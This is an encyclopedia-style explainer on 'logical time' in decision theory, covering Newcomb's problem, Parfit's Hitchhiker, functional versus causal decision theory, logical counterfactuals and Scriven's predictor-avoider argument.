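# Logical time: which computations come before which, and whether the order can loop

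## What is logical time, and how does it differ from clock time?

Logical time is an informal idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. One computation is earlier than another in logical time if its result can affect the other's result, regardless of when each one happens in clock time. The idea arose from puzzles in which somebody predicts a choice before it is made. An agent who follows clock time in these puzzles treats the prediction as already settled, and often ends up with less money than an agent who reasons as if her choice came first, as it does in logical time. Logical time has no generally accepted definition, and in some cases its order seems to loop.

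*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) explains the idea with a game of chess. A player considers moving her bishop, plays out the continuation in her head, finds that she loses in several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but it still exists as a piece of logic, and the real game depends on its outcome. That makes the real game logically later than the imagined one. The order in clock time is the same here, because the player thinks before she moves. But clock time applies only to her thinking, since the line of play itself has no date and would lose whenever she worked it out.

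### Computations and influence

A computation here is a specific program run on a specific input. Logic fixes its output even when nobody knows what it is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and one may finish a week before the other, but a person who reads 7336 on the first can be nearly sure what the second will show. Each calculator's work is a physical event with its own date, but both carry out the same computation, which has no date.

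Influence is harder to define. A natural definition is that computation A influences computation B if B would have had a different output had A had a different output. In easy cases, the code shows this influence. For example, a chess program evaluates a line of play, gets back the value "lost", and picks another move because of that value. But A could not have had a different output. As Yudkowsky and Soares concede, a decision function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 always equals 7336. A claim about what would follow if a computation had an output that it does not in fact have is called a logical counterfactual, and the supposed relation of influence behind such claims is called logical causality. Whether anyone can make good sense of this relation, for instance by drawing computations as nodes in a diagram and setting their values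 by hand, is a large and separate question.

In clock time, nothing comes before itself, and if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. We would want any order of earlier and later to share these two properties. Together they rule out loops, in which two computations each come after the other or one comes after itself. If A came before B and B before A, then A would come before itself. Such an order need not rank every pair of computations, so two sums in unrelated programs may have no order between them.

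It is not obvious that influence has either property. Suppose that B returns a pair of numbers, the first copied from A and the second not, and that C reads only the second. A influences B and B influences C, yet A makes no difference to C. One can repair this by treating B as two computations, so the second property is mostly a matter of careful bookkeeping. The first is where the real disagreement lies. (The "logical clocks" of distributed computing are a different thing: Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, used counters to order physical events by the messages that machines actually send one another, and he could assume loops away, because a system in which an event happens before itself did not seem to him physically meaningful.)

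### An agent's past and future

Discussions of logical time rely heavily on causal graphs, which are drawings of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the season affects both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, either of these makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The standard theory forbids any path of arrows that leads back to its starting point, so the arrows in every such graph give an order of earlier and later. Scott Garrabrant, in *The Main Talk (It's About Time)*, accordingly treats the causal relations that Pearl's methods recover from data as temporal ones. This order doesn't require a clock. *Against Time in Agent Models* describes an agent and its surroundings as one large graph in which every node is a self-contained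 local computation and the agent is some part of the graph, with no shared moment at which everything updates.

Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied much of the vocabulary of logical time by imagining an agent as a single node in such a graph. Another node is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from it to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to it. All the remaining nodes are space-like separated from the agent, a term he borrows from relativity, where it describes two events that no signal could travel between. Someone computing the value of every node in turn could compute a space-like separated node before or after the agent and get the same results.

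The past in this sense is roughly what the agent observes, and the future is what it controls. Neither has to match clock time. For example, a coin tossed last week is space-like separated from the agent if it left no trace on the agent's observations or way of thinking. The agent also doesn't know everything in its past. If somebody picks a coin's bias at random and then tosses the coin many times in front of the agent, the bias is in the agent's past because it affects what the agent sees, but the agent can only estimate it. Garrabrant gave this example when a critic pressed him on his suggestion that one might split a half-observed fact into an observed part and an unobserved part. He granted that the separation is not clean.

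An agent may not want this control. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." An agent who assigns it 0.3 makes it true and should have assigned a higher probability, while an agent who assigns it 0.8 makes it false. The agent's belief determines whether the sentence is true, so its truth lies in the agent's logical future, and evidence the agent gathers beforehand does not help. The usual arguments for reasoning with Bayesian probabilities assume that facts do not depend on whether anyone believes them, so Garrabrant concluded that those arguments do not cover facts in an agent's logical future.

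### Choices that somebody has predicted

Newcomb's problem is the standard reason for wanting an order other than clock time. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise leaving it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time in similar cases and has since left.

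The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that Nozick saw a conflict here between two standard principles. By dominance, the agent should take both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. By expected utility, the agent should take only the opaque box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. An agent who takes both gets $1,000 for certain and the million only when the predictor errs, which comes to $11,000 on average. With these amounts, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate for taking one box to have the higher expected utility.

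In clock time, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Adherents of causal decision theory, who hold that an agent should weigh only what her act causes, therefore treat the contents as given and take both boxes. The argument for the opposite order is that the predictor has to build some representation of the agent, whether in her head, on scratch paper or in a computer, and find out what it does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent's decision function as an input into the predictor's decision function. So the contents of the box depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns, and so does the movement of the agent's hand. The procedure's output, taken as a computation, comes before both, and only the movement of the hand comes last. If the predictor is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still there, much as a calculator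 with an occasional fault is still a good guide to another doing the same calculation.

A defender of two-boxing can accept all this and still say that when she chooses, she controls her hand, not an abstract function, and that her hand moves after the predictor has left. She may add that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that last reply because the predictor pays agents for what they choose, however they arrive at the choice. The idea of logical time doesn't settle this dispute, but it gives the one-boxer a way to describe her reasoning without claiming to change the past.

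Logical time also distinguishes cases that look alike in a table of frequencies. In the smoking lesion, a companion puzzle to Newcomb's problem, a lesion in the arteries makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers die of cancer more often, but whether someone has the lesion does not depend on what they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore hold that the decision to smoke has no bearing on the cancer, and they recommend smoking in this puzzle and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

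In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent counts her own death as a loss of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying. But an agent who would therefore refuse to pay cannot honestly promise to, so her expected loss is $990,000. An agent who would pay expects to lose $10,990, if the driver misjudges honest people as rarely as liars. The lift comes before the payment in clock time, but in logical time the driver's verdict seems to come after the decision about payment, because it depends on what the agent's decision procedure would output once she is safely in the city.

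Demski makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman has seen many faces, and the hitchhiker is a computation much like others he has met, so he can judge her without retracing her reasoning. Demski attributes this likeness to a logical fact, much earlier than either of them, that governs how expressions relate to behaviour. The verdict and the payment then share a common ancestor, as smoking and cancer do in the lesion puzzle, and it is less clear that the payment comes before the verdict. Whether the hitchhiker can influence Ekman's opinion depends on whether the earlier fact includes the output of her own decision procedure or concerns only people who resemble her.

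The example that first made the term "logical time" appealing also involved the face-reader, Ekman, according to dranorter, a commenter on Demski's post who writes as someone involved in the term's beginnings. Ekman has caught the hitchhiker lying, and she wants a second chance. Repeating her promise won't help, because she is the same person who lied a moment ago. She has to show that she has since thought the matter through, considering both an earlier self who got the lift and did not pay, and a later self whom Ekman, having learned his lesson, left to die. She must also show that more thinking during the drive will not change her mind again. In effect, she must already have made a decision that, by the clock, she will make only in the city. On this picture, thinking moves an agent later in logical time. The commenter wondered when two agents would have any incentive to measure that time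 in compatible ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the Hitchhiker is equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The agent sees the contents before choosing, which puts them in the agent's past in Garrabrant's sense. But the predictor filled the box according to the choice, so the contents are also in the agent's future. This apparent loop is partly due to loose description. The predictor consults the agent's program on the input "two full boxes", and that computation has a definite output even if the agent never sees two full boxes. The computation comes before the filling, which then determines the input the agent actually receives. Apparent loops are harder to resolve when two agents predict each other.

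### Two players who each come second

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who follow this reasoning both defect and get $1,000 each. If the players are exact psychological twins, a single computation determines both choices, so neither player comes before the other in logical time.

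For players who are not twins, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, an assignment of strategies such that no player could do better by changing only her own. The definition doesn't involve time, but a question of order arises when we ask how the players could reason their way to an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, and each player can reach it without first working out the other's choice, because defection is the best reply to anything. But when two drivers approach each other and must each pick a side of the road, each wants to match the other, so each needs the other's choice as an input to her own.

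Demski describes an agent who tries to predict something as trying to place herself later than it in logical time, and two agents who try to predict each other as competing to be later. In a Nash equilibrium, each comes later than the other. He says that traditional game theory in effect relies on "loopy logical causality", but he leaves open whether that is a fault. Prediction may be a kind of time travel that really does put loops into the order, or it may be that the order cannot loop and game theory's models are wrong to include loops.

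### Origin and standing of the term

The term "logical time" came out of a conference call between Abram Demski, Daniel Demski, Alex Mennen and perhaps Corey Staten and Evan Lloyd. Abram Demski does not remember who used it first. Garrabrant used the idea in a July 2018 post that divided an agent's world into the past, the future and everything space-like separated from the agent. Abram Demski published his own introduction to logical time on 20 September that year.

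Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and warns readers not to take it too seriously. He is interested in defining it formally only through a formal account of logical causality. For him, a picture of logical time is just a picture of logical causality, and the extra notion "adds nothing, formally". This seems right, because a theory of which computations influence which would also give their order, and without such a theory logical time is only a manner of speaking. A dispute over whether the choice in Newcomb's problem "really" precedes the filling of the boxes is therefore a dispute over whether one influences the other.

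In a comment on the post, Gordon Seidoh Worley called "logical" an odd label and preferred to speak of functional theories of time, which treat time by what it does rather than what it is made of. Demski kept the word because it points to a paradox: logical truth is timeless, but any logical system has to prove things in some order, which gives a notion of time based on what follows from what. This suggests one way to make logical time precise, but two systems with different axioms may reach the same theorem at very different points, whereas influence was supposed to hold between the computations themselves.

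Garrabrant later separated two problems with logical time: nobody understands where the order comes from or how an agent could learn it, and the order appears to contain loops. He set the first aside and worked on the second, which he thinks arises because logical time and physical time are entangled. For someone simulating Newcomb's problem atom by atom, it is useful to have an order in which the filling of the boxes comes before the decision. Yet those atoms make up an agent that should not decide as though its choice had no influence on the boxes. Garrabrant agrees that there can be several orders, one from the agent's standpoint and another from the physicist's, but he does not think this removes every loop. His main hope is to keep abstract and detailed descriptions of the same thing apart. Setting the first problem aside has a drawback, however, because whether the order loops depends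 on what counts as influence between computations.

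## What would make one computation a cause of another?

The usual test for influence is to change one thing and see what else changes. A gardener can switch on a sprinkler to find out whether it makes the pavement slippery, but nobody can change the output of a computation in this way. For example, a calculator that tests whether 7 divides 1331 prints "no", because 1331 = 7 × 190 + 1. To ask what would follow if "yes" were correct, we have to suppose that 7 divides 1331. Since 7 also divides 1330, it would then have to divide their difference, 1. That is false, and any statement can be derived from that falsehood.

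In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares such suppositions with proofs by contradiction. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including the contradiction that ends the proof. By that standard, if the agent's program in Newcomb's problem had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. An account of logical causality therefore needs either a way to suppose something impossible without reaching contradictions, or a way to find influence without supposing anything impossible.

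### Programs that call other programs

Programmers already have a diagram of dependence, the call graph, which shows which routines call which others. It suggests a simple definition, in which A influences B if B runs A as a subroutine and uses the result. The chess program that evaluates a line of play and then picks another move fits this definition exactly. One can mostly read the arrows off the code or a record of the run.

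This order cannot loop among programs that finish. If A had to wait for B's result and B for A's, neither would ever return. This holds even for programs that call themselves. A program may find the factorial of 5 by first calling itself to find the factorial of 4, but these are two different computations. Yudkowsky (2010) warns in *Timeless Decision Theory* against confusing algorithms with computations. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, a template whose output depends on its input, while 678 × 987 is a computation with a single output.

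However, it is hard to say exactly what "uses" means. B might run A, multiply the result by zero and return 5. Saying that A's result makes no difference here means that B would still have returned 5 if A had returned something else, and the call graph seemed to avoid claims of that kind.

A more serious weakness of the call graph is that one program can reason about another without running it. Suppose that A adds up the first billion odd numbers one by one. B contains the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², so it reaches A's output in a single step and never calls A. Newcomb's predictor may work like this. Even if she runs a model of the agent, it is her own copy, so the call graph has an arrow from the copy to the forecast but none from the agent's own deliberation. The call graph therefore leaves out most of the cases for which people wanted logical time.

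### A node for the answer itself

Yudkowsky proposes adding the answer to the causal graph. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The same factory made both, so an ordinary causal graph connects them through the factory. You inspect both machines transistor by transistor and confirm that they work, but you don't do the multiplication. Somebody tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

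In the ordinary graph, once you know the full starting state of both machines, the two displays should be independent, because knowing about the factory adds no information about either. The graph therefore implies a probability of 25% that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168, so a ticket paying $100 on that combination would be worth $25. But Yudkowsky points out that nobody who trusts the calculators would pay ten cents for it. He therefore adds a node for the abstract product, with an arrow to each display. The node represents our uncertainty about the product and does not imply that the product could vary.

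This is a good argument for having such nodes, but it only concerns what to believe. An agent moves from belief to influence when she sets the value of one of the nodes directly, as in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the agent has a probability distribution P and a graph G, and one node in the graph stands for the output of her own decision procedure on this same model. The model can include this node without circularity because the agent only needs a name for the output, not its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

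In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the opaque box, and the act and the box together determine the money. The agent sets the node to "one box" and leaves alone everything that is not downstream of it. Following the arrows outwards, she finds that her body takes one box for certain and that the opaque box is very probably full. She then goes back, sets the node to "two boxes" and follows the same arrows, and this time the opaque box is very probably empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the procedure returns whichever output came out better, which is "one box". In symbols,

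FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where x is what the agent has observed, V is her payoff, E is the expected value, and "do" is Pearl's operator for setting a node by hand. The FDT inside the brackets is the name of the node.

Causal decision theory applies the same surgery to the node for the physical act. The opaque box is not downstream of that node, so the surgery doesn't change its contents, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The two theories therefore differ over which node the agent sets. The post *Decision theory* describes another option, in which the agent sets a node for her "innards", the physical make-up that the predictor scans. This agent also takes one box, and she supposes nothing impossible, because she could have had a different brain.

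The direction of the arrows between computations determines what an agent holds fixed when she decides and what she recomputes. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, she leaves the parents of her node as they are and recomputes its descendants, even those whose values she already knows. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the arrow runs from her decision procedure to the prediction, so she recomputes the contents of the second box even though she can see the million in it. If the arrow ran the other way, she would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes.

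Yudkowsky and Soares supply the graph as an input rather than deriving it. They would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the scenario in which it is true, but nobody knows how to define one. With such an operator, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They call finding the right graph "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can represent such dependence at all. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from the theory's supporters, raises similar doubts. It suggests that timeless graphs may only be able to model one exact algorithm running in two places.

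### What a choice can tell an agent, and what it can change

Timeless decision theory instructs the agent to treat her choice as settling her own computation and "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". Gary Drescher quotes this rule in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). The rule makes far too many things dependent on her choice under a natural reading of "dependent", in which computation B depends on computation A if supposing an output for A lets the agent infer B's output.

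Suppose a reliable predictor computes the millionth digit of pi and forecasts whether an agent will press a button. The predictor writes 1 on a card if the digit is odd or the agent will press, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The agent reads a 1. If she presses the button, she can infer that the digit is even, and if she doesn't, that it is odd. On the natural reading, the digit depends on her choice, so an agent who had bet on "even" would pay for the chance to press.

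The surgery gives the sensible answer if the graph is right. The card is downstream of both the digit and the choice, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, she recomputes the card, even though she has already read it, and leaves the digit alone. This works only because the graph has an arrow from the digit to the card and none from the choice to the digit. Leaving out that second arrow is easy with pi, since everyone is sure that pressing buttons has no effect on it. It is harder to be sure that a hitchhiker's choice has no effect on a driver's theory of faces that happens to cover the hitchhiker. In that case, we can't draw the graph without assuming what we wanted to find out.

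### Programs as causal models

Research on the logic of conditionals offers a way to define influence without supposing anything impossible. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, analyse "if this were so, that would be so" as a claim about what a program does after an intervention. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) defines an intervention as a change to the program's code that holds some variables at fixed values, usually with side effects on others. One replaces whatever the program would have written to a variable with a chosen value, runs the altered program and checks which other variables have changed. The original program still returns what it always did. The counterfactual is a claim about the altered program, whose output is also determined by logic.

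Ibeling and Icard prove that their axioms for such conditionals are complete for four classes of programs, meaning that every valid principle follows from the axioms. They also show that testing whether a set of these conditionals can all be true is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) extends the approach to programs that make random choices.

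*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) considers only "monotone" programs, whose variables can be put in an order of influence, so it does not show that influence among variables cannot loop. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020), which credits Icard (2017) with the procedural view of causal models, also discusses a class of programs in which direct influence is well-founded, meaning that no chain of influence runs backwards forever. The 2019 paper defends its restriction on the ground that a monotone program represents some process that generates data. That is reasonable for a simulation of the weather, which has a direction of its own. But an agent reasoning about a program that reasons about her has no such process to appeal to, and it is in doubt whether an order of influence exists.

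Two calculators that check whether 7 divides 1331 illustrate this approach. One divides 1331 by 7 and finds a remainder of 1. The other factors 1331 into 11 × 11 × 11 and finds no 7 among the factors. Both print "no". If we put the two into one large program and force the first to print "yes", the second still prints "no", and vice versa. So neither calculator causes the other's answer, which seems right. But the answers agree because 7 does not divide 1331, and neither program has a variable for that fact. The programs also share no subroutine, since they use different methods.

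In a graph like Yudkowsky's, we would add a node for whether 7 divides 1331, with an arrow to each calculator. The arithmetical fact is then their common cause, and setting it to "yes" changes both displays. But other calculators may have to change too. Suppose a third tests whether 7 divides 1338. Since 1338 is 1331 + 7, it must give the same answer as the first two, so perhaps its display should also change. A fourth tests 1330 and prints "yes", but it may now have to print "no", because 7 cannot divide two consecutive numbers. If we change everything that follows from the new answer, we are back to the contradiction. We could instead change only the calculators that test 1331, but then we have imagined a world in which 7 divides 1331 but not 1338, and we have to justify stopping there.

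Schwarz raises the same difficulty about decisions. Suppose functional decision theory recommends one act in one problem and a different act in a second. When an agent supposes that the theory had recommended a different act in the first problem, may she hold its recommendation in the second fixed? If not, the theory could recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing a different act in a different situation.

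### Quantities that determine each other

7 divides 1331 exactly when it divides 1338, so each fact determines the other, and it is hard to see why either should come first. Similarly, in physics, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance, so anyone who knows the resistance can work out either quantity from the other. With a battery, it is natural to say that the voltage causes the current. But a current source keeps the current constant while the voltage varies. A contributor to the discussion of *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* still prefers to put voltage first, describing a current source as a device that adapts its voltage to produce a constant current. Both descriptions fit the measurements. One can choose between them by looking at how the device works, but not from the equation alone.

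For numbers, the code can serve as the device. Suppose one program sets n to 8 and doubles it to get m, while another sets m to 16 and halves it to get n. Both end with n equal to 8 and m equal to 16, but intervening on n changes m only in the first program. So n comes before m in the first program and after it in the second, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether 8 or 16 comes first.

This result is satisfactory if each computation is tied to its program, but less so for functional decision theory. There, the predictor's forecast is supposed to depend on the agent's output even if the two compute it in quite different ways, and an order specific to one program does not extend to a predictor who uses different code.

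### Which computation is a machine running?

A shared node also requires there to be a fact about which computation a physical system performs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. The discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* illustrates the problem with a calculator from a foreign land that works like ours but puts a minus sign in front of its answers. The same wiring can be interpreted in two ways. If the minus sign means there what it means here, the calculator finds the answer and then negates it. If people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the calculator performs the same computation as ours and only the notation differs.

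A defender can reply that the two machines are connected on either reading, since anyone who sees one display can work out the other. The graph can have a single node with two styles of display, or one node and its negation, and surgery changes both displays in either case. That seems to me to answer the objection for simple relabelling, but it helps less with approximate likeness, as when a predictor works from a rough sketch of the agent's character. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that a full statement of functional decision theory needs non-trivial theories of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. One could also treat the graph as subjective, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities, but this gives the agent another way to go wrong.

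In an example from Schwarz, an agent's choice depends on whether her decision and her father's count as the same computation. She is sure that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If a single node gives the theory's output in this problem, her father's choice is downstream of it, so she has children in order to have been born. An agent who treats her father's choice as settled has no children and a better life.

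A supporter might answer that her father had different observations, so he ran the procedure on a different input. That is strictly correct, but Newcomb's predictor doesn't have an exact copy of the agent either, so a standard strict enough to exclude the father may also exclude many predictors.

### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz also doubts that impossible suppositions leave an agent with coherent probabilities. While she supposes that her procedure returned "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it returned something else. She is then certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. He asks why she shouldn't instead suppose something contingent, namely that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, as some possible agents are.

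Alexander Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, develops this into a defense of the theory in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean either whatever algorithm she runs in the scenario she is imagining or the particular function she actually runs. On the first reading, its output could have been different because she could have run another algorithm. This reading still leads to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion puzzle, and it suits people, who rarely know their own algorithm. The impossibility arises only if an agent is certain which function she implements and stays certain whatever output she supposes. A program that can read its own source code might be in this position.

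For such agents, Kocurek distinguishes the "not" and "and" that a theorist uses to state the laws of probability from the "not" and "and" that the agent thinks with. When the agent supposes a contradiction, he treats her as changing what her own terms mean. The theorist's words keep their ordinary meanings, so the agent's probabilities can still obey the theorist's laws. Kocurek admits that this is not a complete theory. A set of terms can be reinterpreted in very many ways, and which of these are reasonable depends on the context.

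The contingent reading has a drawback for logical time, which is that it makes the forecast depend on which program the agent runs, a relation between two facts about the world. This works well for a predictor who scans the agent. But suppose the agent has a twin who came by the same program independently. If the agent had run another program, the twin would still be running the original one. Yudkowsky and Soares want dependence even here, and they mention two species that arrive separately at the same decision theory. They also considered and rejected having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. The predictor forecasts the function she actually uses, so she would again have to suppose something impossible, that this function behaves as if it were another one.

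Jessica Taylor would rather do without logical counterfactuals. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she describes a robot that learns its source code, believes it can take action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it simulates the code on the same observations and gets X again. If it still believes it could have taken Y, it seems to need a world in which the same code returns Y.

Her first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is undecided, it can consider statements of the form "if I take X, then Q" and choose the action with the best guarantee. Once it knows that it took X, every such statement about a different action Y is trivially true and therefore useless. A question that is open to one reasoner may be settled for another who has computed for longer, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. I think logical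 time on this view could only be the order in which a reasoner discovers things, and it would differ between reasoners. The robot might also prove too early what it will do, a technical problem that belongs with the theories that measure counterfactuals by the length of proofs.

Taylor prefers her second alternative, in which the robot's code depends on its policy. Had the robot taken Y, it would have had different source code and would have seen that code when it looked, so this world contains no contradiction. But supposing a different action also requires a difference earlier in clock time, because the programmers must have typed different code.

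A commenter objected with the example of a robot that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always gives a reward of 10, and going right, which gives 5. To evaluate going right, the robot must imagine a world in which its program goes right despite everything it has learned. Such a world may be strange in other ways, and going right might give 100 there. The robot could then go right because of a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine that a program built to maximise its reward picks the smaller one. The commenter then found the approach more plausible but expected the problem to remain. I agree with the commenter, because the strangeness of the rival account doesn't make the rewards in Taylor's imagined worlds relevant to the robot's actual choice. Taylor says that the theory is not well worked out, but she thinks it has the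 advantage that no contradiction prevents anyone from working it out.

### Who draws the arrows?

There is no accepted rule for drawing the arrows between computations. Pearl's methods help little, because they infer arrows from how variables change together, and a computation's output never changes. Running a program on many inputs doesn't solve this, because each input makes a different computation. Kocurek doubts that any one graph suits every case. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs bring them the most reward, though he still wants an account of how an agent should assess these dependencies.

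Arbital treats this freedom as an advantage. Nobody can inspect a counterfactual world, so a rule for imagining one cannot be false in the way that a claim about the actual world can. As Arbital puts it, "Counterfactuals were made for humanity, not humanity for counterfactuals." A causal decision theorist's rule is also a choice, and it sometimes gives the wrong value for the act that the agent goes on to perform. Suppose that two thirds of people take one box, and that an agent who doesn't yet know her own decision uses this as her estimate that the box is full. She values taking both boxes at about $667,667. She takes both but receives only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice.

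Even defenders of this freedom accept some limits. Someone who imagines that 91 is prime should imagine it prime everywhere, since a world where it is prime on some occasions and composite on others is absurd even to someone who hasn't noticed that 7 × 13 = 91. By the same reasoning, an agent should not imagine her procedure returning one answer when she runs it and another when an exact copy does. This supports giving copies a shared node, but it doesn't settle which way the arrow points between two different programs that each reason about the other. An agent who can choose her own arrows can always avoid loops, but she may then leave out a dependence that affects her payoff. For example, if two drivers each pick a side of the road by predicting the other, a graph with an arrow in only one direction omits one driver's dependence on the other.

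## Does simulating an agent always place the simulator later?

Simulation is the clearest case of one computation coming after another. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of an agent's program to the end, gets the output "one box" and puts the million in the opaque box. She uses the program's output, so she depends on the program in the call graph. She also needs more steps than the program does, because simulating it step by step takes as many steps as the program itself, and acting on the answer takes at least one more.

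The number of steps in a computation does not determine how many seconds it takes, however. A predictor whose computer is a thousand times faster than the agent's can run in one second a deliberation that will take the agent almost seventeen minutes. The forecast then comes before the agent's decision by the clock, but after a complete run of the agent's program in logical time.

That run belongs to the predictor's own copy. Her forecast always comes after the computation she simulates, but it comes after the agent's decision only if the copy and the agent perform the same computation. If she gives the right program the wrong input, for example that the transparent box holds $10,000 instead of $1,000, her forecast comes after a computation that the agent never performs.

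### Forecasts that skip the run

A predictor can also forecast a choice without simulating the agent, as Ekman does when he reads the hitchhiker's face. A lender who has watched a thousand borrowers can likewise forecast what a new one will do from how the others behaved. The forecast and the decision then both come after a fact about such people, and neither has to come before the other.

Demski argues that a predictor who gets ahead of an agent in this way must give up some accuracy. Any method other than running the computation has some chance of failure, so the agent's deliberation always adds a little information that the forecast lacked. He thinks this breaks the loop that seems to arise when an early predictor forecasts a late agent. If the lender is right 99 times in 100, then in the remaining case the borrower's thinking made a difference that the lender could not see.

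This is too strong as a general rule. A predictor who knows the formula for sums of odd numbers can forecast a billion-step addition exactly without doing it. Demski answers that the axioms of predictors who rely on proofs might be inconsistent, but for ordinary arithmetic that risk is tiny and does not grow with the length of the addition. A simulator has to take more steps than the program it simulates to learn that program's output. A predictor can avoid those extra steps by using a theorem or, less reliably, a pattern learned from similar cases.

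### A predictor and an avoider

Philosophers discussed agents who each try to come after the other long before anyone spoke of logical time. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows what data the predictor has about her and can work out anything that follows from it before she must choose. Suppose the data correctly imply that she will turn left. She can then repeat the predictor's calculation, get "left", and turn right, which makes the implication false. So the data imply either something false about her choice or nothing at all. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because she can reconstruct it.

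The chooser could toss a coin instead, but then a guess would be right half the time. Scriven calculated that, with n options, repeating the predictor's calculation is worth u/n more to her than choosing at random, where u is the value she puts on surprising the predictor. He concluded that exact laws could govern everything she does without making her choice predictable, even in principle, although somebody could still explain it afterwards. His proof does not cover a predictor with a skill that nobody can reproduce, such as a clinician who makes reliable prognoses but cannot say how. The chooser could still surprise this predictor if she found an equally good clinician.

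Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found an unstated premise in Scriven's proof. The argument must give the predictor enough time to finish her calculation, because a failure only for lack of time shows nothing about what is predictable in principle. The chooser, whom they call the avoider, also needs enough time to finish hers, or she will never learn which prediction to falsify. But the amount of calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider does, and vice versa. Scriven took for granted that some pair of amounts would be enough for both, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

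Counting steps shows why the premise fails when both agents simulate. If the predictor can take P steps and the avoider A steps, and each tries to run the other's whole calculation and then act on it, the predictor needs P to be greater than A, while the avoider needs A to be greater than P. If the avoider has a million steps, a predictor with a million and one can finish, but then the avoider would need a million and two. Lewis and Richardson compare the question to asking whether two nations can find a pair of arsenals that satisfies them both.

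If the predictor finishes and the avoider does not, the avoider never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the predictor runs out of time, she can only guess. This is easy to overlook because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given avoider some predictor has enough time, and for any given predictor some avoider does. It can also mean that the two can have enough time against each other, which doesn't follow from the first meaning. Letting the avoider think for as long as she likes doesn't help, because a predictor with the same freedom would keep going too, and neither would ever stop.

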